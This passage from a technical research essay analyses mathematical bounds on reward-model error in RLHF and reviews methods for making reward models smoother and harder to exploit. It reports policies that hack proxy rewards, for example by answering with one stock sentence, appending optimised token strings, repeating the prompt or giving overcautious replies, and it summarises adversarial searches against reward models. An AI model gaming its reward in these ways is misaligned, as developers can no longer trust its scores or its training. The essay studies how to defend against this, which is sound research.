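In practice, normalisation layers keep the inputs bounded. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2024), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, prove that for n tokens, with vectors of length at most B, the constant is at most

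√3 · ‖V‖ · √(‖A‖² B⁴ (4n + 1) + n),

where V and A are matrices of learned weights. For long texts this grows in proportion to √n, and they show that some inputs reach this rate at realistic lengths. They also measured the steepness of attention layers in BERT, an early language model, on up to 100 tokens. It grew roughly as n^(1/4) on ordinary text and as √n on inputs designed to be sensitive. In GPT-2 it could grow faster than √n even on ordinary text, apparently because longer texts also had larger vectors.

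For a whole model, such bounds quickly become too large to be useful. With 100 tokens, matrices with a norm of 1, and B = 15.5 (about the average vector length Castin and colleagues found in one BERT model), the bound for a single layer is about 8,300. Multiplying it over 12 layers gives about 10^47.

*When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026) calls it natural to assume that reward models are Lipschitz, because real data and weights stay within bounds. In *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers*, Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025) argue that requiring bounded inputs is no great limitation, since a transformer has finitely many possible inputs. Both arguments establish that a finite constant exists, but a finite constant can be as large as 10^47. A bound derived from weights also doesn't cover the true reward, which has no weights.

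### Separating rare spikes from a smooth error

A developer who cannot establish a useful L for all responses can assume less. Let S be a set of responses that contains the spikes, and suppose that the error has a Lipschitz constant of L among all other responses. By the extension lemma used earlier, some function g equals the error outside S and has the same Lipschitz constant everywhere. Let H be the largest difference between e and g on S. The Wasserstein bound applies to g, and the remainder, e − g, is zero outside S and at most H in size on S. Hence

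|E_π[e] − E_π0[e]| ≤ L · W1(π, π0) + H · (π(S) + π0(S)).

The earlier spike has an error of 10 and is 0.05 away from ordinary responses, whose error is 0. If L is 5 elsewhere, g can be as high as 0.25 at the spike, so H is 9.75. When training raises the spike's probability from one in a million to 0.2, the bound is 5 × 0.01 + 9.75 × 0.2 = 2.0, which matches the actual rise in average error.

The split helps more when training doesn't change the spike's probability. In the example where training only replaced "I will" with "I'll", a single steep pair raised the Wasserstein bound from 0.25 to 9.8. If the spike's probability stays at one in a million, the split adds only about 0.00002 to the original 0.25.

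The certificate for a penalty weakens in the same way. If β is at least L, the true gain is at least the penalised gain minus H · (π(S) + π0(S)). If the penalised gain is 0.5 and H is 10, the policy has certainly improved when π(S) + π0(S) is less than 5%.

Another limit on the policy can keep π(S) small even if the developer does not know which responses belong to S. Applying the chi-squared bound to a function that is 1 on S and 0 elsewhere gives

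π(S) ≤ π0(S) + √(π0(S) · χ²(π ‖ π0)).

If π0(S) is one in a million and the chi-squared divergence is at most 1, π(S) is at most about 0.001. With an H of 10, the spike term is then about 0.01. In this case, the Wasserstein distance limits the damage from the smooth part of the error, and the chi-squared divergence the damage from spikes. But in the earlier example of small changes to 100 tokens, the chi-squared divergence was nearly 14,000, so π(S) could be as high as 0.12 and the spike term as high as 1.2.

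Without such a limit, the developer has to estimate π(S) from samples. The split is then useful only if there is an easier test for recognising responses in S than finding their true reward, such as a filter for contentless replies. Otherwise, the developer could average the true rewards and see directly whether the policy had improved.

### Lipschitz conditions that hold with high probability

Transfer-learning theory has a similar condition that counts steep pairs instead of bad responses. Courty, Habrard and colleagues (2017), in *Joint distribution optimal transportation for domain adaptation*, studied predictors that have labelled examples from one source, such as one camera, and must work on unlabelled examples from another. Let γ be a transport plan between the two sets of examples. Their condition, *probabilistic transfer Lipschitzness*, requires that for every λ > 0,

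Prob_γ[ |f(y) − f(y′)| > λ · d(y, y′) ] ≤ φ(λ),

where f is the labelling function, Prob_γ is the probability when the plan supplies the pair, and φ(λ) is the permitted share of steep pairs. Their limit on the predictor's error includes a Wasserstein distance and a term proportional to φ(λ). *Multi-source Domain Adaptation via Weighted Joint Distributions Optimal Transport* (2020) reuses the definition and the proof.

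The same idea works for reward error. Let γ be the cheapest plan from π0 to π, and let R be the range of the error. Along a pair that meets the condition, the error changes by at most λ times the distance, and along any other pair by at most R. So for every λ,

|E_π[e] − E_π0[e]| ≤ λ · W1(π, π0) + R · φ(λ).

In the three-response example, the plan's only route has a slope of 1/6. Setting λ = 1/6 makes φ zero, so the bound equals the actual rise, 0.15. For the spike, setting λ = 5 leaves 0.2 of the probability on a steeper route, so the bound is 0.05 + 10 × 0.2 = 2.05.

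φ depends on the plan, and therefore on the trained policy, so a developer cannot measure it once and rely on it afterwards. Before training, the two policies are equal and the plan moves nothing, so φ is zero however many spikes exist. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models to Input Sequence* (2026) proves that if a language model's outputs are robust on average, only a small share of inputs can be highly sensitive. This result has the same limitation, because that share is defined for a fixed distribution of inputs.

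The distribution is less of a problem in the original setting, because switching to a new camera does not select photographs that exploit the predictor. Policy training, however, selects responses for their proxy reward. Under a Wasserstein penalty, the best policy moves probability from one response to another only where the proxy reward rises steeply relative to the distance between them.

### What happens to rare cases during training

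*Reward Under Attack* allows a rough comparison of reward scores before and after optimisation, though its two tests used different reward models. When the researchers reworded ordinary solutions, the scores from a 7-billion-parameter Skywork process reward model fell by only 0.02 on average (standard deviation 0.05). They then trained a small Qwen policy on competition problems, with a 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork model's score as the reward. The score rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%.

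On new problems, the trained policy's solutions had an average score of 0.641. Rewording them without changing the mathematics lowered the average to 0.472. Because the rewording preserves quality, this drop of 0.169 is a change in reward error. It is about eight times the drop for ordinary solutions, though the two tests used different problems and Skywork models of different sizes, which may explain part of the gap. Even so, slopes measured on ordinary text may be a poor guide to the slopes an optimised policy reaches.

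Steepness does not account for the whole gain. The untrained policy scored 0.246 on the new problems, so 0.226 of the gain survived rewording. Accuracy was so low in training that much of this remaining gain was probably reward error too, but of a kind that changes slowly between paraphrases. In another test, the researchers searched for tokens to append to flawed solutions. A string of 100 tokens raised the smaller Skywork model's average score on new problems from 0.305 to 0.924, or about 0.006 per token. The region of high scores around this string was 2.2 times as large as around random tokens. Strings found in the same way added at most 0.07 for the larger Skywork model and 0.02 for a Qwen model. A penalty on distance can discourage the policy from exploiting errors that change slowly, because it has to move a long way to do so.

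The Qwen model failed differently. When the researchers trained a policy against it, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero, because the policy answered every problem with the same stock opening sentence. If S contains that sentence, π(S) rose to nearly 1.

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, tracked unusual responses throughout training. They built a reward model that represents responses as vectors, leaving out information that does not help to predict preferences. They then measured each vector's *Mahalanobis distance* from those of the starting model's responses, which gives more weight to directions in which those responses vary little. They counted a response as an outlier if a response from the starting model would have less than a 1% chance of being that far away. When four language models were trained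 against ordinary reward models, the share of outliers stayed low at first and then rose sharply. The outliers largely matched the responses that GPT-4 identified as exploiting the reward, for instance by being overcautious or repetitive. The share stayed low when Miao and colleagues used their own reward model as the proxy, with or without a penalty on this distance.

If S is the set of outliers, π(S) therefore started small but grew under ordinary training. But these responses were far from typical ones in that space, so they are not evidence of spikes under its metric. Straight-line and cosine distances did not clearly separate these responses from ordinary ones, and outliers in an ordinary reward model's internal space did not reliably match them. A distance penalty based on those measures would have discouraged them less effectively.

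Rare bad responses do not always become common, as the control runs of Lyu and colleagues showed. The weaker conditions are most convincing in situations like this, where the reference policy gives bad responses so little probability that training hardly ever samples them.

### A measurement that could decide the question

A direct test would measure how steeply the proxy's error changes between reference responses and the responses the policy reaches during training. Before training, researchers would choose a ground metric and sample pairs of reference responses to the same prompts. They would score each response with the proxy and a trusted judge, put the scores on a common scale, and take the difference as the error. A pair's slope is the change in error divided by the distance between the two responses, and λ is the slope that 99% of the reference pairs stay below. At regular checkpoints,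 researchers would sample responses from the current policy, match them with reference responses so that the total distance is as small as possible, and calculate how much of the rise in average error comes from matched pairs with slopes above λ.

If steep pairs contribute almost nothing to the rise in error, even after the true reward has started to fall, then λ · W1 is a sound limit on the damage for that training run, although the true L may be much larger. If they account for most of the rise, a bound based on ordinary responses would have missed most of the damage.

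Matching finite samples overestimates distances, which makes slopes look gentler than they are. Two samples of 100 responses from the same policy will have few texts in common, so the matched distance between them is well above zero even though the policy's W1 distance from itself is zero. Researchers can gauge this bias by matching two samples from the reference policy. They can avoid it by making small, quality-preserving edits to the trained policy's own responses, which also removes the need for a judge. The edits that Wu and colleagues applied to a fixed benchmark could work if researchers repeated them at each checkpoint.

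The test should include policies trained with a Wasserstein penalty at several strengths. Training under such a penalty may stop before the policy reaches the steep routes that do the most harm, and runs without the penalty cannot show how often this happens.

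## Whether smoothness can be trained into a reward model

If such a test found that steep pairs cause most of the harm, a developer could try to reduce the steepness through training. One approach builds a limit on the Lipschitz constant into the network, so that no pair of responses can exceed it. Others train the reward model on examples of its own mistakes, or steer the policy away from regions where the score changes quickly. All of them act on the proxy reward r, but the bound requires the reward error e to be smooth.

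### Networks with a built-in limit

Because the bounds for separate layers multiply, a network's Lipschitz constant is at most 1 if every layer's constant is at most 1. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras et al., 2026) reviews a decade of designs that meet this condition. Some divide each weight matrix by the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. Others use orthogonal matrices, which leave the length of every vector unchanged. This avoids the problem in the earlier example, where the bound of 10^30 was so loose because layers stretched some directions and shrank others.

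These designs have worked best on images. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled them to between 1 and 2 billion parameters in *LipNeXt*, and performance kept improving with size. But they left out self-attention because its Lipschitz constant is hard to control. As of October 2026, Brau and colleagues knew of no transformer with certificates as strong as those of convolutional image models.

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, trained transformers that keep self-attention and still have a known limit. They removed layer normalisation and scaled down the dot products in attention. They also changed how each layer adds to its input. An ordinary layer outputs x + block(x), which can double differences even if the block has a constant of 1. With N layers, they used the weighted average

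((N − 1)/N) · x + (1/N) · block(x),

which has a constant of 1 if the block does. After every training step, they reduced any weight matrix that had grown beyond a chosen norm.

A small model with a Lipschitz constant below 2 reached 60% accuracy at predicting Shakespeare's text. Its loss was lower than a standard baseline's, though the baseline may not have been carefully tuned. Internet text was much harder for models with 145 million parameters.

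| Largest weight norm allowed | Upper bound on the Lipschitz constant | Training tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% |
| 8 | 10^110 | 0.7 billion | 36.5% |
| 16 | 10^264 | 2.8 billion | 39.5% |
| No limit (baseline) | None | 0.7 billion | 39.4% |

With a norm of 1, no layer can magnify differences, so the bound does not grow with depth as it does for larger norms.

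The true constant of the last constrained model is probably far below 10^264. The largest internal value that Newhouse and colleagues saw in it was 160, compared with 148,480 in the baseline, so the model was operating far from the worst case the bound allows. But a certificate can use only a proven constant. The experiments also used models that predict the next token. A reward model outputs a single number, which is easier, so it might lose less accuracy under a tight limit.

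How much the limit restricts the reward model also depends on how distance between texts is defined. Newhouse and colleagues use the largest difference between the texts' token vectors at any one position. They keep each token vector's size at 1 or less, so two texts of equal length are at most 2 apart, whether they differ in one token or all of them. A reward model with a constant of 10 under this distance could still change its score by 20 points when a single token changes.

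Dividing every score by 10 divides the Lipschitz constant by 10 and leaves the ranking unchanged, so a small constant is not an achievement in itself. But when the scores have to predict how often people prefer one response to another, a small constant limits how strong a preference they can predict. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a proxy with constant L can predict a preference probability of at most σ(L · d) between two responses at distance d. Adeola's altered facts were about 0.13 from the originals. With L = 2, measured with the same distance, the reward model could predict at most that 56% of people prefer the correct version. To predict 95%, it would need an L of about 23.

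Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, study which functions a Lipschitz-constrained transformer can represent in principle. Their network takes a single query token and a context, represented as a probability distribution over token vectors. Each layer takes a gradient descent step on a convex function, which never moves two queries further apart if the step is short enough. They prove that such networks can approximate arbitrarily closely any function on a bounded region that has a Lipschitz constant of 1 in the query and a fixed constant C in the context, with distance between contexts measured by W1. The result holds for any number of tokens.

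So a transformer with a limited Lipschitz constant can still represent a smooth reward. But the theorem doesn't show that training would find the right network, and it covers only a restrictive class of functions. In a context of 500 tokens, changing one token moves 1/500 of the probability. If the two token vectors are 2 apart, the contexts are at most 0.004 apart, and with C = 10 the score can change by at most 0.04. A reward that depends on a single "not" somewhere in the context would need a far larger C.

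### Changing only the last layer

A reward model usually computes its score as r = ⟨u, h⟩, where h is the model's internal vector, and the length of u limits the proxy's slope. *HARVE* (2026) edits u directly. It takes pairs of good and reward-hacking responses, finds the directions in which their internal vectors differ, and removes the part of u that lies along those directions. The edited score no longer changes when h moves in those directions, and because removing a component cannot lengthen u, the limit on the slope never rises. The paper tests eight reward models on 1,203 pairs covering 13 kinds of hacking, and reports that the edit improved resistance more than fine-tuning did and preserved general ability. The edit does not address hacking directions that the example pairs did not reveal.

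Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, leave the reward model alone and certify something different. For each sampled response, they calculate how far u could move before the response's score crossed the average for its group. That distance is

|A| / ‖h − h̄‖,

where A is the score minus the group average and h̄ is the average internal vector. Policy training then replaces a positive A with A − ε‖h − h̄‖, its lowest value if u is wrong by at most ε.

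This certificate covers changes to the reward model's weights, not differences between responses, but it contains a Lipschitz assumption. If the true reward is also a weighted sum of the entries of h, with weights within ε of u, then the reward error has a Lipschitz constant of at most ε with respect to h. The correction is a distance penalty with the same weakness as the Wasserstein penalty. A response whose score rises steeply with distance looks reliable, and training continues to favour it. Even so, Ono and colleagues report less overoptimisation, and higher win rates than competing methods in most of their settings.

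### Training on the reward model's own mistakes

Adversarial training is the more common remedy. It searches for responses that the reward model scores wrongly and adds them to the training data with the correct preference. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) introduces Adv-RM, which uses a second reward model to find these responses. Adv-RM trains a language model with reinforcement learning to write responses that maximise r1 − λr2, where r1 is the score from the target (the reward model being improved), r2 is the second model's score and λ is about 10. The responses must also score above the target's average for ordinary responses. Adv-RM keeps the responses on which the two models disagree unusually strongly and pairs each with an ordinary response marked as better.

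The search worked on some of the strongest reward models of the time. Human judges confirmed that the target had scored the worse response higher in 100% of sampled pairs for a 27-billion-parameter Skywork model, 83% for a 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model and 79% for a 340-billion-parameter one. When a large Llama model judged instead, the figure for the 70-billion-parameter model was 24%, perhaps because the attacks also worked on the judge. The targets had different weaknesses. The Skywork model gave high scores to answers that repeated the prompt, the smaller Nemotron model to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the larger one to text without punctuation.

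Bukharin and colleagues then retrained 8-billion-parameter reward models with about 1,000 such pairs. After two rounds, the attack no longer succeeded. Policies trained against the retrained models kept improving for two to three times as many steps as with an ordinary reward model, and accuracy on RewardBench rose slightly, from 83.3% to 84.0%. The process took 672 GPU-hours instead of 224. Adding more than about 1,000 pairs made the final policy worse, which Bukharin and colleagues attribute to a lack of variety in the examples. They also point out that the search misses any mistake that both reward models make.

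Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, use the reward model's own scores to search for responses it scores wrongly. A policy trained to write good responses proposes its most probable next tokens, and the search picks one that lowers the score while keeping the text fluent, which should produce a good response with a low score. The same search with a policy trained on reversed preferences produces bad responses with high scores. Pathmanathan and Huang generated variants for only 5% of the training pairs and retrained the reward model on those that reversed the ranking.

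The new reward models lost less accuracy, on average, when test responses contained padding, repetition or misspellings, but did slightly worse with capitalised words. On unaltered pairs, accuracy fell from 63.28% to 62.69% on one dataset and from 68.75% to 67.01% on the other. With 512 test pairs in each dataset, these drops amount to about 3 and 9 pairs, too few to distinguish from chance. Pathmanathan and Huang do not claim general robustness. They think guaranteeing it would need methods that work on internal representations, because nobody can generate every possible variant of a text.

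How far does a repair extend beyond the examples that prompted it? Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, trained reward models and search engines' ranking models against one type of attack and tested them on others. For a response y and an altered version ỹ, several of their methods add a penalty proportional to

max(0, r(ỹ) − r(y))².

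This penalises only increases in the score, which are the changes a policy can exploit. Robustness to one type of attack often did not carry over to another. Training on paraphrases helped little, although the consistency training of Wu and colleagues had also reduced the damage from other edits. Combining character edits, token swaps, inserted sentences and small shifts in the token vectors worked better than any single method, and it reduced overoptimisation when policies were trained against the reward model.

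None of this bounds the Lipschitz constant L. Adversarial training aims to lower the worst loss near each example, but Brau and colleagues explain that it can only search for that worst case and may miss it. A model's apparent robustness therefore depends on how thorough the search is. Tamber and colleagues allowed up to 512 rounds of edits with 256 candidates in each, and found that smaller searches could make a model seem much more robust than it was.

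Correcting an error can even raise L. Suppose two bad responses lie 0.1 apart and the reward model overrates both by 5 points. If retraining corrects only one, the slope of the error between them rises from 0 to 50, although the reward model has improved. A network usually changes its scores for similar texts together, so retraining would probably correct both to some extent. But the example shows that reducing exploitable mistakes is a different goal from reducing the Lipschitz constant, and the experiments above are good evidence that training can achieve the first.

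### Steering the policy towards flat regions

A developer can also leave the proxy steep in places and train the policy to settle elsewhere. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, maximise

E_π[r] − γ · ‖∇J‖²,

where J is the average proxy reward as a function of the policy's parameters, ∇J is its gradient and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty favours policies whose average reward changes little when their parameters change. The objective contains no distance from the reference policy.

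The theory connects this flatness to accuracy by way of steep pairs. Let P be the probability that two responses drawn from the policy lie within a distance δ of each other and have proxy rewards more than K apart. If the *true* reward has a Lipschitz constant of L*, and K is greater than L*δ, then the proxy's average Bradley–Terry loss exceeds that of the true reward by at least

2 · (σ(K) − σ(L*δ))² · P.

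Two similar responses must have similar true rewards, so a large gap between their proxy rewards must be an error. With K = 2, L*δ = 0.5 and P = 0.1, the excess loss is at least 0.013. The inequality works in one direction only, so a policy with no steep pairs may still produce responses that the proxy overrates.

Results were good on several tasks. The figures for instructions are win rates against reference answers, and the others are accuracy on school arithmetic.

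| Task and size of policy | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, 0.5 billion parameters | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| Instructions, 1.5 billion | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| Instructions, 3 billion | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Arithmetic with a model as judge, 0.5 billion | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Arithmetic with a model as judge, 1.5 billion | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
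| Arithmetic with an exact check, 0.5 billion | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Arithmetic with an exact check, 1.5 billion | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |

Two observations fit the theory. In the unpenalised run with a judge, the gradient grew as the policy began to exploit the judge with stray brackets and invented tags. In a separate summarisation experiment, the gradient, the sharpness of the optimum and the proxy's loss fell together.

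The arithmetic results fit the assumption of a Lipschitz true reward less well. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that the true reward in reasoning tasks may be nonzero only for one exact answer, which would make it non-Lipschitz under most distances. The penalty also helped when a program checked the answers exactly, so part of its benefit must come from something other than avoiding the errors of a learned reward. Ackermann and colleagues found that without the penalty, the policy focused too much on a separate reward for correct formatting. The step from flat parameters to few steep pairs also assumes that responses are continuous and have normally distributed noise, and text doesn't meet either condition.

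They also warn that the penalty could favour a flat region where the proxy is wrong, though they did not see this happen. The policy that answered every mathematics problem with the same stock sentence may have been in such a region. When every sampled response earns the same reward, the policy gradient is zero, so a gradient penalty would not move the policy out of the region. It could help only by making the policy less likely to reach such a region.

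### What a smoother proxy does to the error

Suppose that training does produce a reward model with a small, proven constant. Brau and colleagues stress that a certificate for a classifier shows that its prediction is stable, not that it is correct, and the same applies to scores. Since e = r − r*, the triangle inequality gives

Lip(r*) − Lip(r) ≤ Lip(e) ≤ Lip(r) + Lip(r*).

The upper limit guarantees that the error is smooth only if the true reward also has a small, known Lipschitz constant. The lower limit means that smoothing the proxy cannot remove jumps in the error that come from the true reward.

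Smoothing also lowers the ceiling on useful penalties, since β must be at least Lip(e) and below Lip(r). Combining Lip(e) < Lip(r) with the lower limit gives

Lip(r) > Lip(r*) / 2.

A proxy less than half as steep as the true reward therefore leaves no such β.

In the three-response example, the true reward has a constant of 0.55, so the proxy's constant must exceed 0.275. The simplest way to smooth the proxy is to multiply it by a factor below 1.

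| Factor | Lip(r) | Lip(e) | Useful values of β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.20 to 0.70 |
| 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.08 | 0.08 to 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.20 to 0.35 |
| 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.34 | None |

A little smoothing helps here because the original proxy exaggerated the differences between responses. More smoothing makes the proxy understate them, which also counts as error. The ranking never changes, so even the last proxy would move a policy in the right direction, but the bound could no longer guarantee the improvement.

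Smoothing that targets spikes is more useful, but the fourth response, D, shows its limits. D lies 0.1 beyond C and has a true reward of 0, compared with 2.5 for C, but the original proxy scored it 1 point higher than C. If training limits the proxy's slope to 0.7, D's score must lie within 0.07 of C's, which removes almost all of D's advantage. However, the slope of the error between the two is still at least 25 − 0.7 = 24.3, so no β is useful. The policy's choice then depends on the small difference in score that remains. With β = 0.3, the best policy always writes C if D scores 0.07 lower than C, and always writes D if D scores 0.07 higher.
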